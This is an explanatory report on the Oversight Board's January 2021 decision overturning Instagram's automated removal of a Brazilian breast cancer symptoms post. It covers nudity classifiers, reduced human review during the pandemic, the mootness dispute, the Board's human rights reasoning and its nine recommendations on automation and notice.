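# The Oversight Board's 2021 decision on the automated removal of a breast cancer awareness post

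## Nudity rules, automated removal and the Oversight Board before October 2020

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted photographs of breast cancer symptoms. The rules of Facebook, which owned Instagram, allowed the post, but software removed it as prohibited nudity. The Oversight Board, which Facebook had created to review its content decisions, overturned the removal in January 2021 in one of its first five rulings. The case is known for the Board's further requests, especially that Facebook tell users when it uses automation to act against them and let them appeal to a human.

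### The adult nudity rule and its health exception

The Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity section of Facebook's detailed content rules, the Community Standards, prohibited users from posting images of real nude adults. It counted "uncovered female nipples" as nudity, but not male nipples. The company said it restricted these images because some people "may be sensitive to this type of content" and because the restriction helped "to prevent the sharing of non-consensual or underage content", according to *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the full text of the Oversight Board's later ruling.

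Viewers' sensitivity is a fairly weak reason to remove a medical picture. Concern about consent and age is a stronger reason, and it favours removal in cases of doubt, because a photograph of a breast seldom shows how old the woman is or whether she agreed to its publication. However, Facebook had separate Community Standards against child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent, and the exceptions for consensual adult nudity did not apply to those.

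One of these exceptions, quoted by the freedom of expression organisation The Future of Free Speech (2021), allowed uncovered nipples in breastfeeding and in health-related situations, such as post-mastectomy images, breast cancer awareness and gender confirmation surgery. More generally, the rule allowed consensual adult nudity if the user clearly indicated that the purpose was "to raise awareness about a cause or for educational or medical reasons".

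The exception therefore depended on the user's purpose and how clearly the user had shown it. The same photograph could break the rule in one post and comply with it in another, depending on the words around it. Meta's current *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy (Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021) still makes its allowances conditional on clear intent.

### The shorter rules on Instagram

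Instagram had its own, much shorter rulebook, the *Community Guidelines*. The version online on 15 January 2020 began with a summary, headed "The Short", which told people not to "post nudity" and mentioned no exceptions. A fuller section, "The Long", said that Instagram did not allow nudity "for a variety of reasons", without giving them. The ban covered "some photos of female nipples", but photographs of post-mastectomy scarring and of women actively breastfeeding were allowed, as was nudity in photographs of paintings and sculptures.

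The list did not include breast cancer awareness. It did mention mastectomy scars, but that did not cover pictures meant to help people notice a tumour early, which have to show the breast before any surgery.

Facebook maintained that its Community Standards also applied on Instagram. Instagram's Community Guidelines linked to the adult nudity rule in those Standards but, as the Oversight Board later complained, did not explain how the two texts related or which took precedence. The linked rule explicitly allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness, but a user who read only the Guidelines would reasonably have concluded that Instagram prohibited such pictures.

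### Classifiers and removal thresholds

Facebook enforced these rules with human reviewers and software. The software included a classifier, a machine learning model that estimates how likely a post is to belong to a category, in this case prohibited nudity. Engineers train the classifier on labelled posts, and many of the labels come from human reviewers' past decisions. A Facebook manager quoted by GMA News, a Philippine outlet, described the training material as "thousands if not millions of violating and non-violating examples". The model learns visual patterns that tend to accompany violations and gives each new image a score, which can be pictured as a number between 0 and 1.

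According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a model produces the score, and a separate system then determines whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human review team. This second system needs a removal threshold, the score above which a post is deleted without human review.

In *How We Review Content*, King and Gotimer (2020) wrote that software might remove a post when Facebook's systems were "near-certain" it broke the rules, and would rank the post for review when they were less certain. King directed product management for the company's integrity work, and Gotimer directed its global operations. They did not say what score counted as near-certain. If the threshold were 0.95, for example, an image that scored 0.97 would be removed immediately, one that scored 0.80 would go into a queue for a reviewer to apply the rule and its exceptions,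 and one that scored 0.05 would stay up without review.

This report calls queuing a post for human review "automated detection" and deleting it immediately "automated removal". Both begin with the same classifier score. Wrongly flagging a post for review wastes a little of a reviewer's time, but if the classifier wrongly removes it, the user loses the post, and the company may never find out unless the user objects and somebody reads the objection.

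Lowering the threshold removes more prohibited nudity along with more permitted posts, while raising it spares permitted posts but leaves more work for reviewers or more prohibited nudity online. Meta acknowledges that technology that is "too aggressive" would remove millions of posts that break no rule.

Average accuracy can also hide errors in small categories such as breast cancer awareness. Suppose that software removes a million posts, including 1,000 cancer awareness posts that the health exception permits. If every other removal is correct, 99.9% of the removals are correct. A threshold that looks very safe on average can therefore be a bad one for a particular group of users.

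Facebook's published figures did not separate detection from removal either. The company reported a "proactive rate", which Guy Rosen, its vice president for integrity, defined in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (Rosen, 2021) as the share of the content Facebook acted on that it had found before any user reported it. InternetLab (2021), a Brazilian research centre, noted in a comment to the Board that the rate for nudity on Instagram was 93.5% in the third quarter of 2020, and took this as a sign of growing automation. The figure is good evidence that software found nearly all of the nudity that Instagram removed, but it does not show how often a person then made the decision, because a post that software found and a reviewer took down also counts as proactive.

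### Reduced review during the pandemic

Human review became scarce in 2020. On 16 March Facebook (2020) announced, in a running post about its response to COVID-19, that it would send home all contract workers who reviewed content. Some of the work could not be done from home for safety, privacy and legal reasons. The company expected no noticeable effect on users, but said it might respond more slowly and make more mistakes. Three days later it said it would rely more on automated systems "to detect and remove violating content", and that "as a result, we expect to make more mistakes".

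The same update changed the appeals process, which normally let users ask Facebook to review a removed post again. Users could now say that they disagreed with a removal, and Facebook would use the feedback to improve its accuracy, but it said "we likely won't review content a second time".

The effect shows in the figures for April to June 2020. Instagram removed 12.4 million posts for adult nudity and sexual activity, up from 8.1 million in the previous quarter, Fortune (2020) reported. Appeals on Instagram fell to zero in the same period, according to an analysis of the company's data by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Rosen (2020) explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that appeals dropped because the company "couldn't always offer them". Facebook also did not calculate how common adult nudity was on its services that quarter,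 because it had prioritised removing harmful content over some of its measurements.

The rise in removals may have reflected more nudity being posted or better classifiers rather than more mistakes, but the usual way of checking was gone. The closest measure of errors in Facebook's reports was the number of posts it later restored, and most restorations began with an appeal. EFF examined the figures for a different category, posts that Instagram had removed as terrorist content. In the first quarter of 2020, Instagram removed about 440,000 of these posts, users appealed about 8,100 of the removals, and Instagram restored 500 posts after an appeal and 190 without one. In the second quarter, it removed more than 380,000 and restored 70. It is far more likely that most mistakes went uncorrected because users could not contest them than that the software became that much more accurate in three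 months.

Conditions had improved only partly by the autumn. Rosen (2020) wrote in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, which covered July to September, that the pandemic "continues to disrupt our content review workforce" and that Facebook was reserving its reviewers for the most sensitive material, such as suicide, self-injury and child nudity. For October to December, the quarter in which the Brazilian user posted, Rosen wrote that the company was "slowly continuing to regain" its reviewers and still giving priority to the most harmful content. He did not mention adult nudity as a priority in either report.

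Appeals had come back by then in a limited form. Facebook (2020) told the US Senate in written answers dated 23 December 2020 that users could often choose "Request Review" or register that they "Disagree with Decision", and that the company looked at the post again "in some cases".

In August 2020 King and Gotimer announced that Facebook would use "our automated systems first to review more content across all types of violations", as it had long done with spam. They presented the change as an improvement that would free reviewers for harder decisions and user appeals. They also said that automation worked "without sacrificing accuracy", but published no error rate to support this. When the post went up in October, automated removal was therefore established policy as well as a stopgap for missing staff.

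### The Oversight Board and its powers

The Board grew out of an April 2018 remark by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that he wanted some structure "almost like a Supreme Court" for the company. According to Lawfare, a US publication on law and policy, he announced concrete plans that November, and a draft charter followed. Facebook published the final *Oversight Board Charter* (2019) in September 2019. It named the first 20 members in May 2020, and the Board began taking appeals in October, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook oversight board announces first appeals cases* (2020). The Board was therefore new when the Brazilian user appealed.

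Facebook funds the Board through a trust that the company cannot revoke. Facebook chose the first co-chairs, and together they chose the other founding members. The trustees may dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content.

Users can bring a case once they have exhausted Facebook's own appeals. Under the proposed bylaws set out by Harris (2020) in *Preparing the Way Forward for Facebook's Oversight Board*, a user had 15 days to apply, and the Board would at first hear only complaints about posts that Facebook had taken down. Facebook could also refer difficult cases itself. Requiring users to exhaust the company's appeals made sense as a filter, but in 2020 it made access to the Board depend on a process that Facebook had cut back in March.

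The Board chooses which cases to hear and rejects nearly all those submitted. A panel of five members, including at least one from the region concerned, decides each accepted case, and a majority of the whole Board must approve the decision before it becomes final. Members consider whether Facebook followed its own content policies and values, paying particular attention to human rights norms on free expression. Harris expected a case to take about 90 days from its start to Facebook's compliance with the decision.

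The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding, and Facebook must carry them out within seven days unless doing so would break the law. Facebook must also consider whether it can feasibly apply each ruling to "identical content with parallel context". On rules, software and procedures, the Board can make only recommendations. Facebook must respond to these publicly within 30 days but may reject them.

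This division matters a good deal in a case about a classifier. The Board could order Facebook to restore one picture, but it could not order a different threshold, or a human reviewer for the next user in the same position. Engadget's *Facebook's oversight board's first judgments overturn four moderation decisions* reported that a group of academics and campaigners calling itself the Real Facebook Oversight Board had dismissed the official one as "oversight theatre", partly because it could examine only specific cases and could not reach "deep systemic flaws". That dismissal is too quick, since a published recommendation with a deadline for an answer does put some pressure on a company. Facebook's later conduct in this case helps to show how much.

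On 1 December 2020 the Oversight Board (2020) announced its first six cases, chosen from more than 20,000 submissions, and the Brazilian post was among them. The others concerned a former Malaysian prime minister's remarks about killing French people, a post on China's treatment of Uyghur Muslims, a post about Armenian churches in Baku that contained a slur against Azerbaijanis, a quotation attributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, and a claim that hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin cured COVID-19. Two days later the Board replaced the Malaysian case because a user had deleted the underlying post. The new case concerned what Facebook's *Oversight Board Selects First Cases to Review* (2020) calls a veiled threat based on religious beliefs.

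## The post's removal and restoration, October to December 2020

### The picture and its purpose

The Brazilian user posted a single pink picture, in keeping with "Pink October", an international breast cancer awareness campaign popular in Brazil. The picture's Portuguese title indicated that it was meant to raise awareness of signs of the disease. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, with labels such as "ripples", "clusters" and "wounds" underneath. Five showed uncovered female nipples. The other three showed breasts with the nipple out of shot or covered by a hand.

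The user added no caption, so only the text overlay, the words inside the image, showed the post's purpose. Anyone who could read Portuguese would have found that purpose clear enough for the health exception.

The user told the Oversight Board that the post was part of the national Pink October campaign and showed some of the main signs of breast cancer, which were essential for early detection and saved lives. In the Board's *Public Comment Appendix for 2020-004-IG-UA*, a critical care nurse gave a good reason for using photographs: some of the nurse's patients had thought that "orange-peel skin" referred to the skin's colour, not its texture, or that an "inverted" nipple was upside down.

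The Board did not name the user. It also did not publish the exact dates the post went up and came down, so it is unclear how long the post was visible on Instagram.

### Removal, notice and appeal

A classifier trained to identify nudity in photographs detected the post, and Facebook's systems removed it. Facebook told the Board that both steps were entirely automated.

Facebook told the user that the post violated Instagram's Community Guidelines and quoted the Guidelines. It did not tell users when software had decided to remove a post. Because the Guidelines did not list breast cancer awareness among their exceptions, the notice gave the user little reason to suspect a mistake.

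The user appealed to Facebook anyway, and then to the Board, which had begun accepting cases on 22 October. Facebook's *Oversight Board to Start Hearing Cases* (2020) explained that people who had exhausted the company's own appeals would receive a reference number to use on the Board's website.

According to the Oversight Board's *transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021*, users submitted about 114,000 cases by the end of December, and about 7% of them concerned adult nudity. Board staff longlisted 27 of all the cases submitted, or roughly one in 4,200, and the Brazilian post was the only one from Instagram.

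### What is known about human review

The result of the user's first appeal to Facebook is not publicly known. The Oversight Board used conditional language about it, expressing concern about a wrongful removal "potentially without human review or appeal" and criticising Facebook's reliance on automation "if there was no appeal". Schulz (2021), in *What Do the Facebook Oversight Board's First Decisions Actually Say?*, pointed out that the Board never gave the result of the internal appeal. The Board only repeated Facebook's general statements about the limits of its appeals process.

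When the Oversight Board opened to users, it explained that Facebook would issue the reference number after rejecting a user's final internal appeal. Facebook had therefore presumably rejected this user's appeal. In the autumn of 2020, though, that could have meant either that a reviewer had looked at the picture and agreed with the software, or that Facebook had recorded the user's disagreement without anyone looking at the picture.

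If nobody looked at the post, the user lacked the human check that the Board later recommended. If a reviewer did look at it, that check failed, and more human review would not obviously have helped.

The Board sent Facebook three questions about the case, and Facebook answered all three, but the Board did not publish the exchange. Facebook argued that it was irrelevant whether the removal was automated or a human moderator had reviewed it internally. It wanted the Board to focus on "the outcome of enforcement, and not the method".

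The Board found that Facebook learned of the error only through the Board's own processes. So if a reviewer handled the appeal, that person did not recognise the mistake. Douek (2021), in *The Facebook Oversight Board's First Decisions*, attributed the mistake to the lack of "a human in the loop to correct the error". This may well be right, but the Board did not establish it.

### The date of the restoration

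The Board assigned the case to a panel on 30 November 2020 and announced it the next day. In *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020), timestamped 5:45 a.m. Pacific time on 1 December, Facebook wrote that "upon further review" it had found the removal to be an error and had reinstated the picture. The Board, however, wrote that Facebook restored the post in "early December 2020", after the Board had selected the case and assigned it to a panel.

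Both accounts can be true if Facebook restored the post in the first hours of 1 December. It may have done so hours after the Board's announcement, since a second post from Facebook with the same timestamp described the announcement as "earlier today". NPR also put the restoration after the announcement. Neither Facebook nor the Board gave an exact time.

Facebook may have discovered the mistake earlier. Before making its final selection, the Board sent its shortlist to Facebook's lawyers, who checked whether any legal obligation prevented a review. They were not supposed to reconsider the merits, but the Board reported that in practice Facebook also assessed whether its original decisions had been correct. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook found nine errors among the 27 shortlisted cases. One was an Instagram nudity case, which can only be the Brazilian post.

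The Board did not mention in its 1 December announcement that Facebook had restored the picture. Members of the public had a week to comment, and the description they received mentioned only its removal, so one commenter wrote that "the content should be republished".

The picture had by then been offline for between one and two months. The Board could hardly have got it restored in time for Pink October, because it had started taking appeals only nine days before the month ended. Michael McConnell, one of the Board's co-chairs, nevertheless called the restoration a good example of how "the mere prospect of a board review" had begun to change Facebook's behaviour, NPR reported. That is fair for this post, but the prospect of review could prompt a second look only at posts that the Board had selected, and it had selected very few.

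### The dispute over whether the case was moot

Facebook said in a public post on 1 December that it continued to "welcome the board's review of this case", along with any policy guidance. In its filings to the Board, however, Facebook proposed that the Board decline the case as moot because there was no longer a live dispute to settle. The two positions are hard to reconcile, but the date of the filing is not public, so Facebook may have changed its mind between them.

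Facebook relied on Article 2 of the Board's Charter, which lets users request a review "in instances where people disagree with the outcome of Facebook's decision" and have exhausted their appeals. On Facebook's reading, the case did not meet the requirement of disagreement because the company and the user now agreed that the picture should stay up. Facebook did not argue that the case fell under any of the exclusions in the bylaws, which cover certain types of content and cases that could create legal liability.

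The Oversight Board replied that the disagreement had to exist only when the user exhausted Facebook's internal process. If Facebook could end a case by correcting an error the Board had pointed out, the Board would become part of that internal process and lose its independence. Facebook had also restored the post too late for the October campaign, which the Board called irreversible harm. The user was still entitled to be heard and to receive a full explanation, and a decision could affect identical posts and let the Board advise on automation.

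The Board has the better case on the wording. The clause about disagreement governs who can submit a request. A separate sentence gives the Board "the discretion to choose which requests it will review and decide upon" and doesn't require the disagreement to last. The Charter also directs the Board to determine whether enforcement decisions "were consistent with Facebook's content policies and values", which it can do even after Facebook has reversed a decision. The Board tied the disagreement to the end of the internal appeal, while the text ties it to the submission of the request. This made no difference here because the picture was still down at both points.

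Facebook's reading does have some support, though. The Charter limits the Board to powers "expressly defined" in it, mainly the power to instruct Facebook to allow or remove content, and no article expressly provides for a ruling on a post that has already been restored. The October 2022 edition of the Oversight Board's bylaws also states that the Board "will review cases where people disagree" with Facebook's decision. This wording ties the disagreement to the review itself, which is closer to Facebook's reading. But the same bylaws give the Charter priority in any conflict, and an order to leave a restored picture up still has a practical effect, because it prevents Facebook from removing the picture again.

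Some of the Board's other reasons are weaker than its reading of the text. It wrote that Facebook was committed to taking action on "identical content with parallel context", and that a ruling would therefore affect far more than one post. However, the Charter requires Facebook only to check whether such action is feasible, and only for content that "remains on Facebook". This does little for users whose posts are already gone, and Douek noted that Facebook had not promised to restore similar posts.

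Losing part of the October campaign was a real harm, though the user did not lose the whole month, having posted during it. Schulz thought the Board's language on this point was a bit hyperbolic. A ruling in January could not restore the lost time. As for the right to an explanation, the Charter requires the Board to explain the decisions it makes, but does not entitle every user to a decision.

The argument from independence is much stronger. Douek called the ruling a "strong assertion" of the Board's power over its own jurisdiction, because Facebook could otherwise have mooted any case it did not want the Board to decide. Between October 2020 and June 2021, the Board shortlisted 102 user appeals, and Facebook found that its original decision had been wrong in 38 of them. If each admission had ended the Board's authority, the Board would have lost more than a third of its shortlisted cases,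 whether or not Facebook had acted in good faith.

Under the Charter, the Board can give policy guidance only as part of a case decision or at Facebook's request. If it had accepted that the Brazilian case was moot, it could not have used the case to make recommendations about automated removal unless Facebook had asked for them.

Facebook continued to admit errors after it lost the argument, 17 in the first quarter of 2021 and 12 in the second, so losing does not seem to have removed its incentive to correct mistakes quickly. The Board could already turn down cases to save its few places for live disputes, so it did not need a rule that took away that choice.

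The Board accepted that a case could become moot in other circumstances. It recorded the case about the Malaysian post as moot because the post had been deleted and Facebook had nothing to restore.

### Summary decisions

After the ruling, the Board gave full hearings to a few more cases in which Facebook had admitted an error, including one about the isolation of the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan. Most of the others received only a paragraph in its transparency reports. These paragraphs were not very informative because Facebook had often given no reason for either the removal or the restoration, so the Board's staff had to guess, and marked their guesses with "it seems that".

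In February 2023 the Oversight Board announced a procedure for such cases, called the summary decision. Meta had by then reversed its decisions in about 80 shortlisted cases, and the Board believed these held lessons that could help the company avoid the same mistakes. Under the revised bylaws, as the Board cites them, when Meta acknowledges an error and reverses its decision in a case under consideration, the Board "may select that case for a summary decision". An admission of error therefore makes a case eligible for this procedure, whereas Facebook had offered its admission in the Brazilian case as a reason to drop it.

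The Board used this procedure to settle the matter and did not change the disputed sentence. A later version of the Oversight Board's Charter, which uses the company's new name, Meta, still contains the clause about people who "disagree with the outcome".

Summary decisions bind Meta, but a small group of members approves them without a vote of the full Board, and the Board takes no public comments. They also set no precedent, as the Oversight Board's *Breast Self Exam* (2024), itself a summary decision, states. The first three, published in 2023, concerned a poem about the anti-colonial leader Amílcar Cabral, a metaphorical remark about hanging Peru's president, and a post comparing a woman to a truck, which Meta had wrongly left up.

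The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* page describes standard decisions as including recommendations, and summary decisions only as an analysis of the company's original decision. If summary decisions had existed in 2020, the Brazilian case would have qualified for one, and the Board might then have described a single mistake without making any demands about automation. The Board can still choose a full review after Meta reverses its original decision. When it published the first summary decisions, it cited the breast cancer case as an example of how such reviews had led to some of its most important decisions.

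## The Board's ruling of January 2021

The Oversight Board published its decision on 28 January 2021 together with four others, and ruled against Facebook in four of the five. It rejected Facebook's claim that the case was moot, and found that the removal of the Brazilian post was inconsistent with Facebook's content rules, the values set out in the introduction to those rules, and international human rights law. No member recorded a dissent.

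### Facebook's own rules and values

The Oversight Board had little difficulty applying the content rules, since Facebook had already admitted the mistake. It found that the post fell "squarely within" the exception, so the removal broke Facebook's own rules.

Facebook had quoted Instagram's Community Guidelines to the user, but the Board accepted Facebook's explanation that its Community Standards also applied on Instagram, and judged the post by those standards. This helped the user, because the removal would have looked defensible under the guidelines Facebook had quoted.

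Facebook calls "Voice", its term for free expression, its "paramount" value and limits it for the sake of four others. The Board considered two of these, Safety and Privacy, relevant and saw no conflict among the three in this case. Pictures of early symptoms make medical information more accessible, which serves the safety of everyone at risk of the disease, and nothing suggested that the women in the photographs had not consented. This does not prove that they had, but if Facebook demanded proof for every medical photograph, few people could use the health exception.

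### The three-part test for limits on expression

Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, so the Board relied on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, to apply them to Facebook. The Board mainly used Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which protects freedom of expression. Article 19 permits a restriction only if it rests on a clear and accessible rule (legality), pursues one of the aims that the article lists (legitimate aim), and is necessary for that aim and proportionate to it. The Board held that the removal met only the legitimate aim condition.

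On legality, the Board found that Facebook's two rulebooks were inconsistent, that the company had not told Instagram users which one prevailed, and that its notices added to the confusion by citing only the Guidelines. Legality usually protects people from punishment under rules they could not have known. Here, Instagram users could easily miss the rule that allowed such pictures. They might then believe the notice, decide not to appeal and never post such a picture again. The confusion did not cause the removal, because the classifier relied on learned patterns rather than either rulebook.

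The Board accepted Facebook's aim of keeping out child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent. Article 19 allows restrictions that protect "the rights of others", which include the privacy of people in intimate images and the rights of children threatened by sexual exploitation. But the Board noted that separate Community Standards already covered both kinds of image. A broad nudity ban may still catch abusive images that nobody has recognised as abusive, but it is an indirect way to do so.

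The Board did not assess Facebook's other reason for the rule, that some people are sensitive to nudity. In a comment published by the Board, the Argentine rights group Asociación por los Derechos Civiles argued that this reason resembles the protection of public morals, which Article 19 lists as an aim. But the group added that the UN Human Rights Committee does not allow moral restrictions to be based only on a single tradition. The Board thus avoided the hardest question about the nudity rule, whether a global company may ban pictures of female nipples because some of its users dislike seeing them.

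The Board focused mainly on necessity and proportionality. A restriction must be suited to its protective purpose, be the least intrusive means of achieving it, and be proportionate to the interest at stake. The Board held that removing public-interest information without cause "cannot be proportionate". That would have been enough to decide the case, but the Board also criticised how Facebook had removed the post. It wrote that enforcement that relies on software alone removes too much because software has a limited ability to understand context. As evidence, it cited the software's failure to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top left of the picture, an explanation that Facebook later disputed.

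The Board held automated moderation of adult nudity disproportionate only "without necessary safeguards". It published no error rate, and a single wrongful removal does not show how often a classifier errs. But the Board's conclusion is reasonable even if the classifier is very accurate, because Instagram removes so many posts. If only 1% of its 12.4 million nudity removals between April and June 2020 had been wrong, 124,000 permitted posts would have been removed.

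The Board also conceded that automated technologies are "essential to the detection of potentially violating content", and that automated removal may be necessary for child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent, where delay can cause immediate and irreparable harm. In those cases, however, it wanted Facebook to act under its rules on sexual exploitation and to tell users so. It also wanted Facebook to audit automated removals internally and offer users an appeal to a person. The Board did not explain how software that recognises nudity would determine which rule applied.

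### Discrimination, health and the right to a remedy

The Board's finding on discrimination was fairly narrow. Because the adult nudity rule treats female and male nipples differently, inaccurate software that enforces it will mostly remove pictures of women by mistake. The Board concluded that this would "likely have a disproportionate impact on women" and raised discrimination concerns under the ICCPR and the UN convention on discrimination against women. The inference is plausible, although the Board had no data on who posts the pictures that Facebook wrongly removes, and men can share awareness posts too. The Board did not hold that the distinction between male and female nipples was itself discriminatory, although several commenters had argued that it was, and none of its recommendations would change that distinction.

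The Board linked free expression to the right to health, which includes access to health information. It wrote that awareness campaigns were crucial to early diagnosis in Brazil, and that Facebook's actions therefore put women's right to health at risk as well as their freedom of expression. The Board gave no figures, but a public comment from a group at the University of São Paulo cited an estimate of more than 59,000 new cases in Brazil in 2019, and more than 16,000 deaths among women in 2016. The public health system offered free mammograms every two years to women aged 50 to 69, which left younger women more dependent on noticing symptoms themselves. About 40% of Brazilian cases were diagnosed only at stage III or IV, according to another comment, The Future of Free Speech's *Case 2020-004-IG-UA*.

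The Board's finding on the right to a remedy depended on there having been no appeal, but the Board never established this. Its complaint about notice was stronger, because a user who doesn't know that software made the decision has little reason to explain in an appeal that the system missed the context.

### Outcome or method

Facebook's request that the Board consider only the outcome of its enforcement and not the method has some merit. The user loses the same post whether a machine or a person removes it, and a tired reviewer can make the same mistake as a classifier. The Board's main task under the Charter was to check decisions against Facebook's policies and values, and anyone can do that for the cancer post without knowing how Facebook removed it.

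The Board did not rebut the argument separately, but its answer is clear from the rest of the decision. Proportionality tests the means used, so the Board had to examine how Facebook enforced the rule. The right to a remedy likewise depends on whether a person can correct the software. In defending its decision to hear the case, the Board also wrote that where removal is fully automated, "the content policies are essentially embedded into code" and may be inseparable from it.

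Facebook's written rules allowed the picture under a health exception, but in practice the exception covered only what the classifier had learned to recognise. A review confined to outcomes would have compared the post with the written rule, found a mistake and stopped there. A classifier is also likely to repeat its error each time somebody shares a near-identical picture, because it will probably give that picture a near-identical score, whereas human reviewers may judge the same picture differently.

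Facebook's argument therefore holds for the binding part of the decision but not for the advice. The Board could order that the picture stay up without knowing anything about automation, but to make sensible recommendations for preventing the next mistake, it had to ask how this one had happened.

In Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Review via Facebook's Oversight Board* (2021), Lorenzo Gradoni compared the ruling to *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the US Supreme Court claimed the power to strike down unconstitutional laws. He read "the method" as Facebook's own body of law, from its public values down to its code. By refusing to ignore it, he argued, the Board claimed the power to test that law against human rights, which the Charter had treated as a mere complement to Facebook's rules.

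Gradoni is right about the Board's ambition but overstates the result when he writes that the Board "knocked down pieces of AI code". Unlike a US Supreme Court ruling, which can make a law unenforceable, the Board's decision left the classifier running, and Facebook remained free to reject every recommendation about it. Douek wrote, more modestly, that the Board would "interrogate the systems" behind the outcomes in its cases.

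### The public comments

The Board received 24 public comments and published 23. Eleven came from the United States and Canada, eight from Europe, and five from Latin America and the Caribbean. Three of those five were the same text from the University of São Paulo group, so the Board had only three distinct submissions from the region where the case arose.

Nearly all the commenters wanted the post to stay up. One was more sceptical, and would have rejected it and asked for changes if a diagram or fewer photographs could have conveyed the same information. Her objection applies something like the requirement of the least intrusive means to the user, but under Article 19 whoever restricts speech has to justify the restriction. The health exception also did not require users to show as little as possible.

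Other commenters suggested milder measures Facebook could have taken. The Asociación por los Derechos Civiles proposed warning labels, and the conservative American group Media Research Center proposed a nudity filter that users could switch off. A naturist from New Hampshire wanted a person to review questionable pictures before Facebook deleted them. The Board addressed human review, but only on appeal after a removal. It did not discuss labels or filters.

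Monteiro, Martins and colleagues criticised the nudity rule itself in *InternetLab's comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA*. They argued that it imposed a sexualised view of women's breasts, took one side in a long debate in Brazilian society about the female body, and forced Facebook to decide the gender of trans and non-binary users. Facebook could remove a picture of a trans man's chest if he had not had surgery, even if his official documents recorded him as male, and some Brazilians might wait up to 18 years for an operation. If Facebook could not get a rule about sexual content to work, InternetLab preferred a ban on everybody's nipples to a ban on women's. A ban for everybody would have been more equal, but it would have restricted more speech and done nothing for cancer awareness.

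InternetLab also tried to estimate the number of uncorrected mistakes. Instagram restored 108,300 posts that it had removed for nudity in the first quarter of 2020, but only 3,300 in the second quarter and 3,200 in the third, when the pandemic had disrupted appeals. Monteiro and colleagues inferred that Instagram had probably removed around 100,000 posts by mistake. This is a good argument that many errors went uncorrected, but the number is very rough. Restorations fell by about 105,000 in each of the two quarters, so the same reasoning would give about 210,000 for the two combined. The estimate also depends on the number of mistakes staying the same while removals rose by half.

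The Future of Free Speech pointed out that many symptoms of breast cancer, such as discharge or flaking skin, affect the nipple, so a picture that hid it would have been useless. It urged the Board to adopt the US Supreme Court's obscenity test from *Miller v. California*, which asks, among other things, whether a work appeals to a "prurient interest" in sex and lacks serious value. The Board did not do so. The cancer post would clearly not have been obscene under this test, but neither would much of the nudity that Facebook prohibits, so the test would in effect have replaced the nudity rule.

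### Criticism of applying human rights law to a company

The Board did not need human rights law to reach its result in this case, because Facebook's own rule already allowed the post. Douek noticed that in all five rulings the Board applied Facebook's standards and human rights law separately, reached the same answer under both, and never had to say which would prevail if they conflicted. Human rights law mattered more for the recommendations, because the health exception did not entitle users to notice of automation or an appeal to a human. The Board had to derive those demands from proportionality and the right to a remedy. Objections to its use of human rights law therefore apply mainly to the recommendations.

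Douek (2024) makes the most developed objection in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*. She credits the Board with real independence and some meaningful reforms, but calls its application of human rights law "shallow". Governments and companies restrict speech in very different settings, and in her view the Board has never explained how principles designed for governments should change for a company. Paul Barrett made much the same complaint in Lawfare in 2023.

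In the breast cancer decision, the Board applied the three-part test from documents about states with hardly any adjustment. It did not consider, for example, whether removing a picture from one website is as serious as a fine or a prison sentence, or whether a company may have reasons for a rule that a government may not.

Helfer and Land (2023), in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, are more sympathetic. They note that the Board has elsewhere allowed a private company more discretion over speech than a state, including in its ruling on the anti-Azerbaijani slur, published the same day. They see the Board as a de facto human rights tribunal. Such bodies usually have limited powers, far too many cases and no means of forcing governments to obey. They do the most good by pressing for better procedures and developing the law, not by correcting individual errors. This comparison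 suits the Brazilian case because Facebook had corrected the error before the Board ruled. It is less reassuring about results, since international tribunals can wait decades for governments to comply.

Another concern is that human rights law, as the Board applies it, protects individual speakers better than it protects groups. *Bias in Social Media Content Management*, by Endres, Hedler and Wodajo, describes another Brazilian case. In 2018 Facebook suspended the account of Brazil's national foundation for Indigenous peoples over a post that showed two Waimiri Atroari people in traditional dress, which leaves the nipples bare. Facebook restored the account only after a court ruling. Its rules did not recognize a group's right to its culture, so the case had to be treated as one about speech. The Board did consider the right to health in the cancer case, but it too treated that right mainly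 as a reason to give one user's speech more weight.

Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, considers the Board less effective and less legitimate than the dispute bodies that European governments certify under the EU's Digital Services Act. She argues, among other things, that it applies human rights law inconsistently, can give users little redress, and does not check whether its decisions lead to meaningful changes. The Brazilian user's case illustrates the point about redress, since the user won well after the October campaign was over. Chu nevertheless thinks the European bodies should copy the Board's practice of recommending changes to whole systems.

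### The nine recommendations

The Board made nine recommendations. Six concerned automation, notice and appeals, and three concerned the conflict between the rulebooks. CBS News' *Facebook restores disputed posts after its Oversight Board issues first decisions* instead reported nine for all five rulings together, and Facebook regrouped the nine from this case as six when it replied.

| No. | What the Board asked Facebook to do |
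|---|---|
| 1 | Improve automated detection of images with text overlay, so that it does not wrongly flag posts about breast cancer symptoms for review |
| 2 | Always tell users why it has enforced a policy against them, and name the specific rule within the Community Standard |
| 3 | Tell users when it has used automation to act against their content, and explain in accessible terms what this means |
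| 4 | Let users appeal to a human when automated systems find a breach of the adult nudity rule; act against child sexual exploitation and non-consensual intimate images under the rules on those subjects, with appeals still available |
| 5 | Continuously audit a statistically representative sample of automated removals, to reverse mistakes and learn from them |
| 6 | Publish the number of automated removals under each Community Standard, and the proportion reversed after human review |
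| 7 | Make clear in the short version of Instagram's Community Guidelines that the ban on adult nudity is not absolute |
| 8 | Make clear in the long version that users may show female nipples to raise breast cancer awareness |
| 9 | Explain that Facebook interprets the Guidelines in line with the Community Standards, which prevail in any conflict |

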